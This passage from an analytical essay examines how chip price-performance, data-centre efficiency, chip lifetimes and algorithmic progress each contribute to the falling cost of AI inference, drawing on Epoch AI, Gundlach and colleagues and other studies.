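The recent series all use the peak speed on a chip's data sheet. Actual speed also depends on memory, networking and software, so real gains can be larger or smaller than the gains in peak speed. In Epoch AI's data, the GB300 has about 1.3 times the GB200's peak performance per dollar, but SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.31 times as many tokens per dollar on one large model. Nvidia's comparison of the GB300 with the H200 showed a 35-fold gain, compared with a little over twofold in Epoch AI's data. Nvidia chose its example, and part of the gain comes from software and from linking 72 chips in a rack. Still, peak speed probably understates how much cheaper the newest systems have made inference.

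The price data are also incomplete, because Epoch AI's 2026 series covers only the chip or the module it sits on. For a separate comparison, Epoch AI added each GPU's share of an eight-GPU server, which is closer to what a data centre has to buy. The building and its power supply add further costs, which depend mostly on how many watts the chips draw. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed per watt of each year's top Nvidia GPU grew 55% a year, faster than its speed per dollar. The building cost per calculation should therefore fall at least as fast as the chip cost.

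Changes in number format distort the record more. A chip usually does about twice as many operations a second when the numbers have half as many bits. Comparing an old chip at 16 bits with a new one at 4 therefore makes the change of format look like better hardware. Such comparisons allowed Nvidia's Jensen Huang to claim a 25-fold improvement every five years, known as Huang's law. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that mixing formats nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

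Epoch AI corrects for this by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits, but the correction is incomplete for some new chips. Nvidia's B300 is about 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its corrected score is over 50% higher at 4 bits. A model that still works well at 4 bits does cost less to run, but, as Appenzeller noted, there are then few bits left to cut.

Memory is the most serious omission for AI services, because writing an answer strains a chip's memory more than its processors. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that each year a dollar bought only 7.8% more memory bandwidth (the amount of data a chip can move per second) and 9.0% more memory. If the trends they measured held for ten years, the same money would buy about 31 times as much 16-bit arithmetic but only about twice the bandwidth.

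The cost of an answer may fall by more than 8% a year, because larger batches of users and smaller number formats both reduce the data that a chip has to move for each token. These methods help least with long documents and long coding sessions, because each user's stored text takes up its own memory. So the kinds of AI work that are growing more ambitious may gain the least from faster processors.

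Manufacturing has also become more expensive. Factories make chips on silicon discs called wafers, and each new manufacturing generation tends to cost more per wafer. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) cites a 2004 estimate that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years. Transistors can still get cheaper when wafer prices rise, but by less. If a new generation fits 60% more transistors on a wafer that costs 30% more, each transistor costs 19% less. At the old wafer price, it would have cost 38% less.

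Nvidia's chips have also grown close to the largest area that the printing equipment can expose at once, and since Blackwell the company has joined two pieces of silicon to make one GPU. Some of a new GPU's speed now comes from using more silicon, which costs more to make.

### Ten times cheaper or a thousand times cheaper

All these growth rates assume a constant pace, but some people think the pace is increasing. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that studies like Epoch AI's cover only one technology, the GPU. According to the post, each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off, but another takes over before progress stops. On a chart starting in 1900 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised, the doubling time for price-performance keeps getting shorter. The post put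 it at 0.93 years in 2023.

A constant rate would make computing about 10 times cheaper by 2030, by the post's estimate, while Kurzweil's curve would make it about 1,000 times cheaper. A job that needed $1 million of computing in 2023 would cost about $100,000 in 2030 at the constant rate, or about $1,000 on Kurzweil's curve.

Historical data give the accelerating curve some support. Nagy and colleagues (2011) examined six long-run measures of information technology, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century. They rejected a constant rate of progress for all six and found that doubling times had shrunk. But they could not tell which curve was right, because Kurzweil's fitted about as well as one that reaches infinity on a definite date or two constant rates joined at a break. These curves are close together over the past but diverge widely in the future. Nordhaus's break around 1944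 would make a century of data bend upwards without implying that progress must keep speeding up.

One commenter on the post objected that transistors cannot shrink below the size of atoms and that erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy. The post's author replied that the claim was about price, which can fall even if chips stop getting faster. Nvidia's large profit margin leaves some room for that. According to one commenter's figures, Nvidia had revenue of $61 billion in the year to January 2024, and spent $17 billion on making its products and $9 billion on research. Charging only enough to cover those two costs would have cut its prices by a little more than half. A cut like that can happen only once, and it is far smaller than a factor of 1,000. AMD, which made the chip at the end of the post's chart, had almost no operating profit to give up.

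The most useful evidence comes from a former chip designer, who used a public list of the cheapest computing at various dates. A 100-fold gain in computing per dollar took six years from 1997, nine years from 2003 and eleven years from 2012. The doubling time therefore grew from about 0.9 to 1.7 years, whereas Kurzweil's curve implies it should have shrunk. Epoch AI's figure for 2023 to 2025 is also 1.7 years.

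Progress since the post also fits the slower forecast better. A tenfold gain over seven years implies about 2.5 times as much computing per dollar after two and three-quarter years, and Epoch AI's series rose by 2.5 times between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. With a doubling time of 0.93 years, it would have risen nearly eightfold, even without further acceleration. The comparison is inexact because the post tracks the cheapest computing available, while Epoch AI tracks the average purchase. A new kind of hardware could still return progress to the faster curve, as the post's author hopes, but nobody can predict when from a chart.

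### The next five years

If the measured rates continue, five years would bring these gains per dollar:

| What a dollar buys | Yearly growth | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak performance, all AI chips sold, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 49% (36–66%) | 7.3-fold (4.7 to 12.6) |
| 16-bit speed, Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 40.8% | 5.5-fold |
| 32-bit speed, all GPUs, 2006–2021 (Epoch AI) | 33% | 4.1-fold |
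| Memory size, Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 9.0% | 1.5-fold |
| Memory bandwidth, same chips and years (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 7.8% | 1.5-fold |

A sensible central forecast is that a dollar will buy four to seven times as much peak computing in five years, cutting the cost of each operation by 75% to 86%. Gartner forecasts a slightly larger fall, of over 90%, in the cost of running a large model, but it also counts on savings from other sources. Sam Altman's figure of a tenfold fall every year would compound to a factor of 100,000 over five years. No recorded improvement in hardware comes close to that, so almost all of the fall would have to come from better algorithms and lower margins.

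The errors of such forecasts grow with time in a fairly predictable way. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far constant-rate forecasts should miss and checked the result on 53 technologies. In the simplest version, the expected squared error (in logarithms) is:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K² is the variance of the yearly changes, τ is the number of years ahead being forecast, and m is the number of years of data used. The first term accounts for future surprises and the second for error in estimating the trend. For a forecast five years ahead, the bracket is 13.3 with three years of data and 6.4 with eighteen, so the typical error is over 40% larger with the shorter series. This is a good reason to give the MIT study's 40.8% at least as much weight as Epoch AI's more recent 49%.

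Buyers saw no progress for about eighteen months before Blackwell, so a year or two without it would not show that the trend had ended. Prices also rose in 2026. When progress runs at 49% a year, a 20% rise in chip prices cancels five to six months of it. The long decline in solar panel costs had a similar interruption. Costs had recently risen when Nagy and colleagues made their forecasts in 2013, partly because materials had become more expensive, and the industry expected the decline to resume.

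The record supports the optimists' first premise well for arithmetic but much less well for memory. If memory bandwidth per dollar keeps growing at 7.8% a year, a task that depends entirely on moving data will cost only about a third less to run in five years, unless developers find ways to move less data.

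## What better-run data centres can save

Falling chip prices help data-centre owners only when they buy new chips. Meanwhile, they can waste less electricity, keep their chips busier and run them for more years. They can also try to build their next site more cheaply. These savings can all be compared with the $8.5 billion yearly cost of a 1-gigawatt data centre in Epoch AI's model.

### Overhead power

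In 2007 a typical data centre had a PUE of about 2.5, meaning that for every kilowatt-hour that reached the computers, cooling, power conversion and lighting used another 1.5. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), which draws on a survey that began in 2007, puts today's average at 1.52. That average counts a small old facility as much as a huge new one; weighted by capacity, it is 1.36. New large sites routinely report 1.3 or lower. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, according to Epoch AI, whose cost model assumes 1.14.

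Most of the overhead is cooling. In an air-cooled hall, chillers (in effect, large refrigerators) cool the air that fans blow through the servers. A litre of water absorbs over 3,000 times as much heat as a litre of air for the same rise in temperature, so liquid pumped past the chips can be fairly warm and still cool them. The liquid can then release its heat outdoors without a chiller for much of the year. Evaporating water on site often lowers PUE too, as *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* notes, but it uses more water.

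In Epoch AI's model, the computing equipment uses about $519 million of electricity a year, and overhead adds 14%, or $73 million. Cutting PUE from 1.14 to the minimum of 1.0 would eliminate that overhead, saving about 12% of the electricity bill but only 0.9% of the total yearly cost. At the typical PUE of 2007, overhead would have cost $778 million, so AI sites have already made over 90% of the possible saving.

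Liquid cooling also raises construction costs, by 7% to 10% in the US compared with air-cooled centres of similar capacity, according to *Data centre construction cost trends* (2025) by the construction-management firm Turner & Townsend. For a gigawatt, the extra cost is roughly $100 million to $140 million a year, about the value of the electricity saved by lowering PUE from 1.36 to 1.14, but the newest racks need liquid cooling whether or not it saves money.

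A low PUE is worth more where the power supply is limited. Epoch AI uses peak PUE, the ratio when everything is running at full power, to size a site. A site with a 1-gigawatt connection can power 714 megawatts of computing equipment at a peak PUE of 1.4, and 833 megawatts at 1.2. The extra 17% of computing could earn far more than the lower PUE saves on electricity.

PUE also leaves out overhead inside the computing equipment, so even a perfect PUE would not reduce it. Epoch AI estimates that in GB200 systems, only about 57% of the equipment's power reaches the GPUs. The rest goes to other processors, networking, storage and similar parts.

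### Busy chips and full batches

An idle chip costs almost as much as a busy one because its owner has already paid for the chip, the network and the building, and saves only some electricity. The GPUs in a GB200 rack draw about 1.2 kilowatts each. Since only about 57% of the equipment's power reaches them, each GPU takes up about 2.1 kilowatts of a site's capacity, and a gigawatt supports roughly 480,000. Epoch AI's yearly cost figure, spread over all of these GPUs and every hour of the year, comes to about $2.00 per chip-hour. The minimum is $1.35, but reaching it would require racks that draw only 100 kilowatts each. At $2.00 per chip-hour, each useful hour costs about $4.00 if the chips work half the time and about $2.50 if they work 80% of the time.

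The model assumes equipment draws 71% of its rated power on average, which is a rough guide to how busy it is. Raising that average to 90% would yield about 27% more work for $0.16 billion of extra electricity. The cost of a given amount of work would fall by about 20%, equivalent to saving $1.7 billion a year. A chat service can't easily reach 90% on its own, since it needs enough chips for its busiest hours. But its owner can use the quiet hours for training, or for jobs whose results customers don't need immediately.

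A chip can also be busy all day and still work inefficiently. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, shows why with a simple model of short requests on one chip. The chip reads the AI model from memory once for the whole batch and does separate arithmetic for each user. It does both at the same time, so the slower task sets the pace:

time per token = the larger of (model size ÷ memory speed) and (users × arithmetic per token ÷ processor speed)

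Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour, reads 4 terabytes a second and does 1,000 trillion operations a second. It runs a model with 20 billion parameters of two bytes each. Reading the model's 40 gigabytes takes 10 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at two operations per parameter, takes only 0.04 milliseconds per user.

| Users in the batch | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million output tokens |
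|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ms | 100 | $5.56 |
| 10 | 10 ms | 100 | $0.56 |
| 250 | 10 ms | 100 | $0.02 |
| 500 | 20 ms | 50 | $0.02 |

In this example, arithmetic speed becomes the limit at 250 simultaneous users. A provider with only ten users at a time on this model pays 25 times as much per token as one with 250. Popular services therefore have a large cost advantage over small ones, even on identical chips.

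Faster replies cost more because the provider has to split the model across several chips, so that each reads only part of it. The chips then have to combine their results several times in every layer, which takes longer with more chips. By Erdil's formula, Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, reaches its top speed of 234 tokens a second on 26 H100 chips. At that speed the chips spend about 60% of the time waiting for one another, and adding more would slow the replies. The fastest provider on Nvidia chips reached about 150 tokens a second in 2024, so the formula gives a reasonable upper limit.

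In this simple version, a service running at top speed costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest possible service. The premium for speed is larger in real services. Chips exchange more data as the number of users grows, so a fast service needs smaller batches, and fewer users share the cost of each pass through memory.

Batching produces more tokens for the same $8.5 billion. Popular services already run large batches, so most of the remaining saving probably has to come from customers who accept slower replies.

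### How long the chips last

At an 8% cost of capital, Epoch AI's yearly cost of $8.5 billion corresponds to computing equipment that lasts a little over five years. A three-year life would raise the yearly cost by $4.5 billion, to about $13 billion, while a seven-year life would lower it by only $1.5 billion.

The saving is real only if the chips stay useful for longer. Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected life, an accounting practice called depreciation, so assuming a longer life lowers the reported yearly expense without changing what the company paid. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses over four years but only $5,000 a year over eight.

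In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, accused the big cloud companies of using this effect to inflate their profits. He argued that they were assuming longer lives for their equipment even though Nvidia brings out new products every two to three years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Albany Advertiser, *Big Short investor Michael Burry accuses AI hyperscalers of artificially boosting earnings*). Bryant (2025), in *AI Bubble Is Ignoring Michael Burry's Fears*, estimated that an AI chip lasts perhaps five years, much less than the railways and fibre-optic cables of earlier investment booms.

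Chips last longer than the critics' figures suggest. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google's cloud service retired Nvidia's P100 nine years after its launch, and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight. Chip failure was not the reason in either case. Cloud companies typically assume that chips last six years. In one academic cluster, operators replaced 0.36% of A100 chips and 0.82% of H100s a year. Those rates are based on only six replacements in total, but even several times as many failures would hardly change the average life.

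A working chip may still earn too little to justify its price. When defenders noted that customers had fully booked chips more than three or four years old, Burry replied in a post carried by Webull that this did not justify longer depreciation, because it confused physical use with economic value. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

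The rental market of 2026 has favoured the companies so far. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, signed contracts into 2029 for A100s, a chip from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Demand for chips that old is strong evidence against a three-year life. But rents for older chips rose during a shortage, and the article attributes these chips' continued profitability to limited power and older facilities. An older building often can't power or cool a modern rack, so newer chips can't easily replace the old ones there.

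If supply were plentiful, old chips would have to compete with new ones on price. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, as in Epoch AI's chip data, work that rents for $2.00 on a new chip would rent for about $0.27 five years later. The old chip might still cover its electricity costs, but it would earn most of its lifetime income in its first few years, as Zeoli also argues. The usual accounting, however, spreads a chip's cost evenly over time. CoreWeave's lenders, for example, spread it over six years and assume no resale value at the end, according to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). After three years, the chip would still be on the books at half its original price, though a new chip could do the same work for about 30% of that price.

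Burry therefore seems wrong about how long chips stay useful, but he may still be right that companies write them down too slowly. High rents for old chips mostly benefit the chips' owners, not customers. Keeping chips in use for longer makes AI cheaper only when the old chips add enough capacity to bring rents down.

### Construction

In Epoch AI's data on large AI sites, construction, including land and grid equipment, accounts for $12 billion of the $38 billion up-front cost of a gigawatt of capacity. The rounded shares in Epoch's yearly model imply a slightly higher figure of $14 billion. Spread over the life of the buildings, $12 billion comes to about $1.6 billion a year.

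Turner & Townsend's 2026 index gives a very similar price for North America, averaging $12.06 per watt, or about $12 million per megawatt, according to CairoScene's *Middle East Ranked Cheapest Region to Build Data Centres* (2026). The average is $12.76 in Europe, $12.10 in Asia and $9.93 in the Middle East. These prices are for a standard 60-megawatt design, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Middle East ranked most cost-competitive for data centre builds*, so a much larger AI campus could cost more or less per watt.

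The construction cost index rose 9.0% in 2024 and 5.5% in 2025. International Business Times' *US Data Center Construction Costs Surge 13%* (2026) reports that US costs rose 13% in 2026, more than twice the global rate and about three times the average of the past decade. Developers are competing for the same workers, materials and electricity supplies, and want their sites finished sooner. A 13% rise adds about $0.2 billion to the yearly cost of a new gigawatt of capacity, almost three times what a perfect PUE would save.

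A cheaper building shell would save very little, because the shell and other architectural work make up 9% of construction costs in Turner & Townsend's breakdown for liquid-cooled US centres. Electrical systems account for 48% and mechanical systems, mostly cooling, for 33%. Some AI centres can save on backup power because their users tolerate interruptions better than ordinary cloud customers.

Experience can also lower costs in new markets. Lagos was the seventh most expensive city in the 2024 index but fell to 27th a year later, as local suppliers and builders became established. In the busiest US markets, demand currently outweighs any such effect.

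Building a data centre somewhere cheaper can save more than redesigning it. Construction costs $15.01 per watt in Silicon Valley, and the North American average is 20% lower. In the United Arab Emirates it costs $9.20 per watt, 24% below that average. For a typical US site, a 20% cut in construction costs would save about $0.3 billion a year.

### The savings ranked

These estimates use optimistic but imaginable improvements to Epoch AI's standard site:

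| Improvement | Yearly saving per gigawatt | Share of $8.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average load rises from 71% to 90% | $1.7 billion, for the same work | 20% |
| Computing equipment lasts seven years instead of about five | $1.5 billion | 18% |
| Construction costs 20% less | $0.3 billion | 4% |
| PUE falls from 1.14 to 1.0 | $0.07 billion | 0.9% |

The order of the top two improvements is uncertain, because power draw is an imperfect measure of useful work and nobody yet knows how long today's chips will remain worth running. Together, the four improvements would cut the cost of a given amount of computing by about 37%. An owner can make each of them only once, whereas chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, which gives the same saving in about 14 months.

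## How much of the fall in AI prices comes from hardware

A dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year, and most savings from better-run data centres are available only once. The price of AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen much faster, by a factor of five or more a year on most estimates. Something other than hardware must therefore explain most of the fall, so Premise 2 fails in its causal sense. Hardware's share of the fall depends on which price one tracks, and hardware may account for most of the fall for the oldest and weakest models.

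### Falling prices at the same score

In 2025 Epoch AI picked milestones on six benchmarks, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. For each milestone, it listed the successively cheaper models that scored at least as well and fitted a constant yearly rate of decline to their token prices. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. For GPT-4's level on the science questions, they fell 40-fold a year.

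The 40-fold annual rate comes from a line fitted to prices that fell from $37.50 per million tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $0.12 for Phi 4, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, in December 2024. Those two prices give a 312-fold fall in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year. The fitted rate is higher because the line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. The 900-fold annual rate has even less support, because it extrapolates to a full year from four models released within seven months, over which the price of matching GPT-4o on the same questions fell about 60-fold. Epoch AI warned that the fastest drops were recent and might not last.

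A newer estimate measures the cost of answering a question, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 13-fold a year across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In their most striking example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA-Diamond for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents.

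They also found that the price of reaching a given score falls more slowly over time. It falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports far slower falls, mainly because he groups models by price instead of performance. He compiled 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 and estimated how long the price in each tier took to halve:

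| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Time to halve | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 47% |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 36% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.59 years | 18% |

The flagship trend explains only 3% of the variation in flagship prices, so it is hardly a trend. Sorting models into price tiers hides most of the fall that Epoch AI measured. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in 2023. By 2025 Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that does better on most benchmarks, cost $0.10. Much of that 300-fold drop comes from moving from an expensive tier to a cheap one, so it doesn't count as a fall within either tier. Du's rates do describe the price changes for a customer who always buys from the same tier.

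Du also estimates that GPU hardware contributed −0.9% of the fall in costs. He doesn't show how he calculated this figure, so it deserves little weight, though better-documented studies also find that hardware accounted for the smaller share of the fall.

If sellers passed on all the savings from better chips, the price of an unchanged model would fall by about a third each year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year. Sellers may have kept some of the savings on old models as profit. Prices across the market, adjusted for quality, fell by about 52% a year, so customers got cheaper AI mainly by switching to newer models.

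### The design of *The Price of Progress*

Gundlach and colleagues made the most careful attempt to separate the causes. They used archived web pages from Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks AI models, to record the lowest price any provider charged for each model between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI had already recorded how many tokens many of these models used on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a mock version of the American mathematics competition AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks. They multiplied these token counts by the prices to get the cost of running each model on each benchmark.

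Gundlach and colleagues then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price among models with the same score. A value of −1.67, for example, means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near the top, where each extra point is harder to get, so a step from 90% to 95% is almost twice as large as a step from 50% to 60%.

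The main results include only the best-value models, leaving out any model if an earlier one had scored higher for less money, since a buyer who cares only about price and score would never choose it. This left 53 observations for GPQA-Diamond and only 13 for SWE-bench Verified.

They also ran the regression on open-weight models alone. Competition between hosts should keep the prices of these models close to the cost of running them, whereas a closed model's price can fall simply because its margin shrinks. The table gives the yearly factor by which prices fell, with 90% intervals:

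| Benchmark | Best-value models | Best-value open-weight models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.8 (2.1 to 6.8) |
| AIME | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 7.0 (3.7 to 13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | Too few models | 1.6 (0.4 to 6.9) |

A factor below 1 means that prices rose, so the software engineering data are consistent with no fall. This matters because software engineering is the closest of the three to the work businesses pay for. The cost of that benchmark also includes many cached tokens (text the model has already processed). The study had only current prices for these, so it would miss any earlier fall in those prices.

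These falls are smaller than most of Epoch AI's 2025 estimates, and Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Their data start in April 2024, so they miss the first year after GPT-4, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Counting tokens is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Roodman and Bye also measured the cost per question and still found that it fell 13-fold a year.

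### Splitting the fall into its causes

The causes multiply. If chips get 1.5 times cheaper to use and software needs a third of the computing, the cost falls 4.5-fold. Their shares of the total therefore add up only in logarithms:

ln(total fall) = ln(margins) + ln(hardware) + ln(algorithms)

For GPQA-Diamond, prices fell 5.3-fold for all best-value models and 4.6-fold for the open-weight ones. The ratio, about 1.15, is the estimated effect of shrinking margins. Gundlach and colleagues divide the open-weight figure by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of 3.2 for algorithmic progress. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.14 for margins, 0.36 for hardware and 1.17 for algorithmic progress, which add up to 1.67, the logarithm of the 5.3-fold fall. Hardware's share is therefore 0.36 ÷ 1.67, or 21%.

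Gundlach and colleagues' divisor of 1.43 seems to be a mistake. It assumes hardware costs fall 30% a year, since 1 ÷ 0.70 is 1.43. But they cite Rahman (2024), whose title is *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*. If a dollar buys 1.30 times as much computing after a year, the same computing costs 1 ÷ 1.30, or 77%, of what it did, so costs fall 23% and the right divisor is 1.30.

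As it happens, 1.43 is closer than 1.30 to Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49 for all AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025. The choice changes the split for GPQA-Diamond as follows (rounding makes some rows add up to 101%):

| Yearly hardware factor | Hardware | Margins | Algorithms | Yearly algorithmic factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 (Rahman) | 16% | 9% | 76% | 3.5 |
| 1.43 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 21% | 9% | 70% | 3.2 |
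| 1.49 (Epoch AI, 2023–2025) | 24% | 9% | 68% | 3.1 |
| 2.00 (Epoch AI, from mid-2024) | 41% | 9% | 50% | 2.3 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's figure for the switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That figure best matches the dates of the price data, but it describes newly sold chips, and providers were still answering many requests on older ones. The resulting 41% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a central estimate. For this benchmark, the most reasonable estimate of hardware's share of the price fall is a fifth to a quarter.

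For AIME, using the same method with a hardware factor of 1.49, hardware accounts for 16% of the price fall, margins for 37% and algorithms for 47%. The algorithmic factor is again 3.1. The role of margins changes, but the study can't measure it precisely because the intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap so much. Sampling error alone could put hardware's share of the price fall for GPQA-Diamond anywhere from 16% to 45%.

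The threefold algorithmic gain also depends heavily on counting only the best-value models. Among all open-weight models, the GPQA-Diamond price fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than it should have fallen from better chips alone. Taken literally, this would mean algorithms got worse. Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers design many models for other goals, such as fast replies or abilities that these benchmarks don't test. That is plausible, but it means the threefold gain went to customers who chose the best-value models.

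Their outside check is also weaker than it looks. They say their result resembles that of Saad-Falcon and colleagues, whose experiments found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025 with hardware held constant. But that is only about 1.8-fold a year. If algorithms improved that slowly, hardware's share would be well above a quarter.

Still, hardware accounts for less than half of the price fall for the best-value models in every reasonable version of the calculation. This fits what happened in 2026, when token prices kept falling while GPU rental prices rose.

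### Where the software savings come from

Four techniques account for much of what the decomposition calls algorithmic progress.

In **distillation**, a developer has a large model answer many questions and trains a small model to imitate the answers. These worked examples suit the small model better than ordinary internet text. The developer pays for the large model's answers once and saves money on every later request. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation may help explain why prices fell fastest at the highest scores. Developers can repeat it whenever a better large model appears, which makes it the most promising of the four.

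**Mixture-of-experts models.** An ordinary (dense) model uses every parameter to produce each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups called experts, and a small component, the router, picks a few experts for each token. Du notes that one DeepSeek model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which cuts the arithmetic 18-fold.

The saving in cost is smaller than 18-fold, because a dense model could do equally well with fewer than 671 billion parameters. All the experts also have to stay in memory, and when hundreds of users share a chip, their tokens use different experts, so the chip reads most of them. Small providers therefore gain less from the design than large ones. In the data of Gundlach and colleagues, mixture-of-experts models offered much of the best value at higher scores, but dense models were cheapest at the lowest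 scores. The dense models levelled off at an error rate of about 40% on GPQA-Diamond. The mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage.

Developers can lower a model's precision by rounding its parameters so that each takes up fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the rounded model fits on one chip instead of two, and the chip moves a quarter as much data for every token. Rounding too far makes the answers worse.

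When a request begins with the same text as the previous one, caching lets the provider reuse the intermediate results stored for that text. Gundlach and colleagues put the price of a cached token at about a tenth of the normal price.

Caching matters most for agents, which typically send the whole history of a job back to the model at every step. Agents take 20 to 100 steps per task, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a 2026 conference talk. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the model has to process 2.55 million input tokens without caching, although only 100,000 are new. If caching cuts the price of the repeated tokens to a tenth, the input bill falls by 86%. The stored results take up scarce high-bandwidth memory, so providers move some of them to slower, cheaper memory, as SemiAnalysis describes.

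Some of these savings need new hardware as well as new software. A provider gets the full benefit of 4-bit numbers only on chips that can calculate with them, but Epoch AI's measure of chip performance corrects for shorter numbers, so the saving counts as algorithmic. The same is true of savings from mixture-of-experts models that run efficiently only when fast links join dozens of chips. The split between hardware and software therefore depends partly on how savings are classified, and this method assigns more of them to software.

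### Where hardware counts for more

Hardware's share also depends on how fast prices are falling. Chips improve at the same rate whichever model runs on them, so hardware explains little of a very fast fall and much of a slow one. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. With a hardware factor of 1.49, the shares vary widely:

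| What the price buys | Yearly fall | Share from hardware |
|---|---|---|
| A score that a model has just reached (Roodman and Bye) | 75-fold | 9% |
| GPT-4's level on GPQA-Diamond (Epoch AI) | 40-fold | 11% |
| Highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores (Gundlach and colleagues) | 31-fold | 12% |
| Average of five benchmarks (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | 16% |
| Best-value models on GPQA-Diamond (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5.3-fold | 24% |
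| A score first reached two years ago (Roodman and Bye) | 4.7-fold | 26% |
| Lowest range of GPQA-Diamond scores (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.7-fold | 75% |

The 1.7-fold figure is probably low because models had reached those low scores well before April 2024, so the steep early fall in prices was over when the data began. By then developers had shrunk the models and competition had cut margins, which left better chips as the main source of savings. The figure is sometimes taken as a sign that AI prices are falling more slowly than people think, but this explanation is more likely.

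If today's best models follow the same path, their prices will fall quickly at first, mostly because of software and competition, and later at a pace closer to that of hardware costs. The hardware optimists may then be right about old, simple uses of AI, such as sorting emails, but wrong about how new abilities become affordable.

Long agent sessions may be another exception. They rely heavily on memory and the links between chips, which peak speed doesn't measure. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips using an index that covers all three. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, applies this index to chip sales. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of raw computing became about 1.8 times as useful for agents.

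That gain would raise the factor of 1.49 to about 2.6 a year, enough to explain over half of the GPQA-Diamond fall. This is surely too much for GPQA-Diamond itself, whose questions are short, and Li's figures cover a later year. But it suggests that raw speed understates how much new hardware has helped agents. NVIDIA says that its GB300 rack can run up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the older H200, though power is only a small part of the cost.

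Test scores are another source of doubt because they tend to overstate the abilities of distilled models. Developers may train models on questions that resemble the test, or the test questions may leak into the training data, which researchers call contamination. When Zhu left out benchmarks with signs of contamination, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated yearly rate of price decline, originally 0.73 log points, changed by 0.49 log points. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of tests.

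Such errors affect the measured fall in price but not the measured progress of chips. If the useful fall in price on GPQA-Diamond was really threefold a year instead of 5.3-fold, hardware's share of it would be 36% instead of 24%.

Cheap computing for research may also explain some of the improvement in algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, acknowledges that a shortage of computing for experiments could hold back AI research, but leaves this constraint out of the model. Distillation also depends on computing, since someone first has to train the large AI model.

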